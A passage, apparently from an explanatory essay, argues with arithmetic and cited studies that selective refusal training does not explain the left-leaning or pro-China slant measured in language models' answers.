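*q* = 0.5 / (1 − *R*), so *R* = 1 − 1/(2*q*).

The model would have to decline at least 22% of the questions to reach a left-leaning share of 64%, and 37.5% to reach 80%.

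Some published results fail this test by a wide margin. Before Chen, He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, it answered 87% of their economic questions with a left-leaning view, 9% with a right-leaning view and 4% neutrally, so 91% of the answers that took a side leaned left. To produce that result, a balanced model would have had to decline about 45% of the questions, more than ten times the 4% that got neutral answers.

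This calculation doesn't rule out every effect of refusal training, because training can replace an answer instead of removing it. If a model has learned to avoid a right-leaning answer and the test offers only two options, it may choose the left-leaning one. If it did this for half of its 50 right-leaning answers, 75% of all its answers would lean left without any refusals. Forced-choice tests are therefore a poor way to rule out refusal training as the explanation, even though they leave little room for refusals. Free-text answers are better evidence if researchers count hedged ones separately.

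Slanted answers about China are another example that selective refusal doesn't explain well. Osmonbekov reports that when Waight and colleagues compared answers in Chinese and English, raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. These models answered in both languages, so the difference lies in what they wrote. State media in the training text is a more likely cause, especially since extra training on such text produced a similar shift in Llama 2.

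Base models give the strongest reason to doubt that refusal training creates the slant. OLMo 3's base version, which had not been through refusal training, had the same pattern of stances as its post-trained versions. Refusals can't have created those stances, but they could have made them look stronger. If a base model would give 60 left-leaning answers for every 40 right-leaning ones, and its assistant version declines to give half of the right-leaning ones, the left-leaning share rises from 60% to 75%. To measure this effect in a real model, researchers would have to suppress its refusals without adding any political content and ask the same questions again. Terry came close to this by accident by rewarding models for blunt opinions about sports teams, but their political answers were too incoherent afterwards to reveal an underlying lean.
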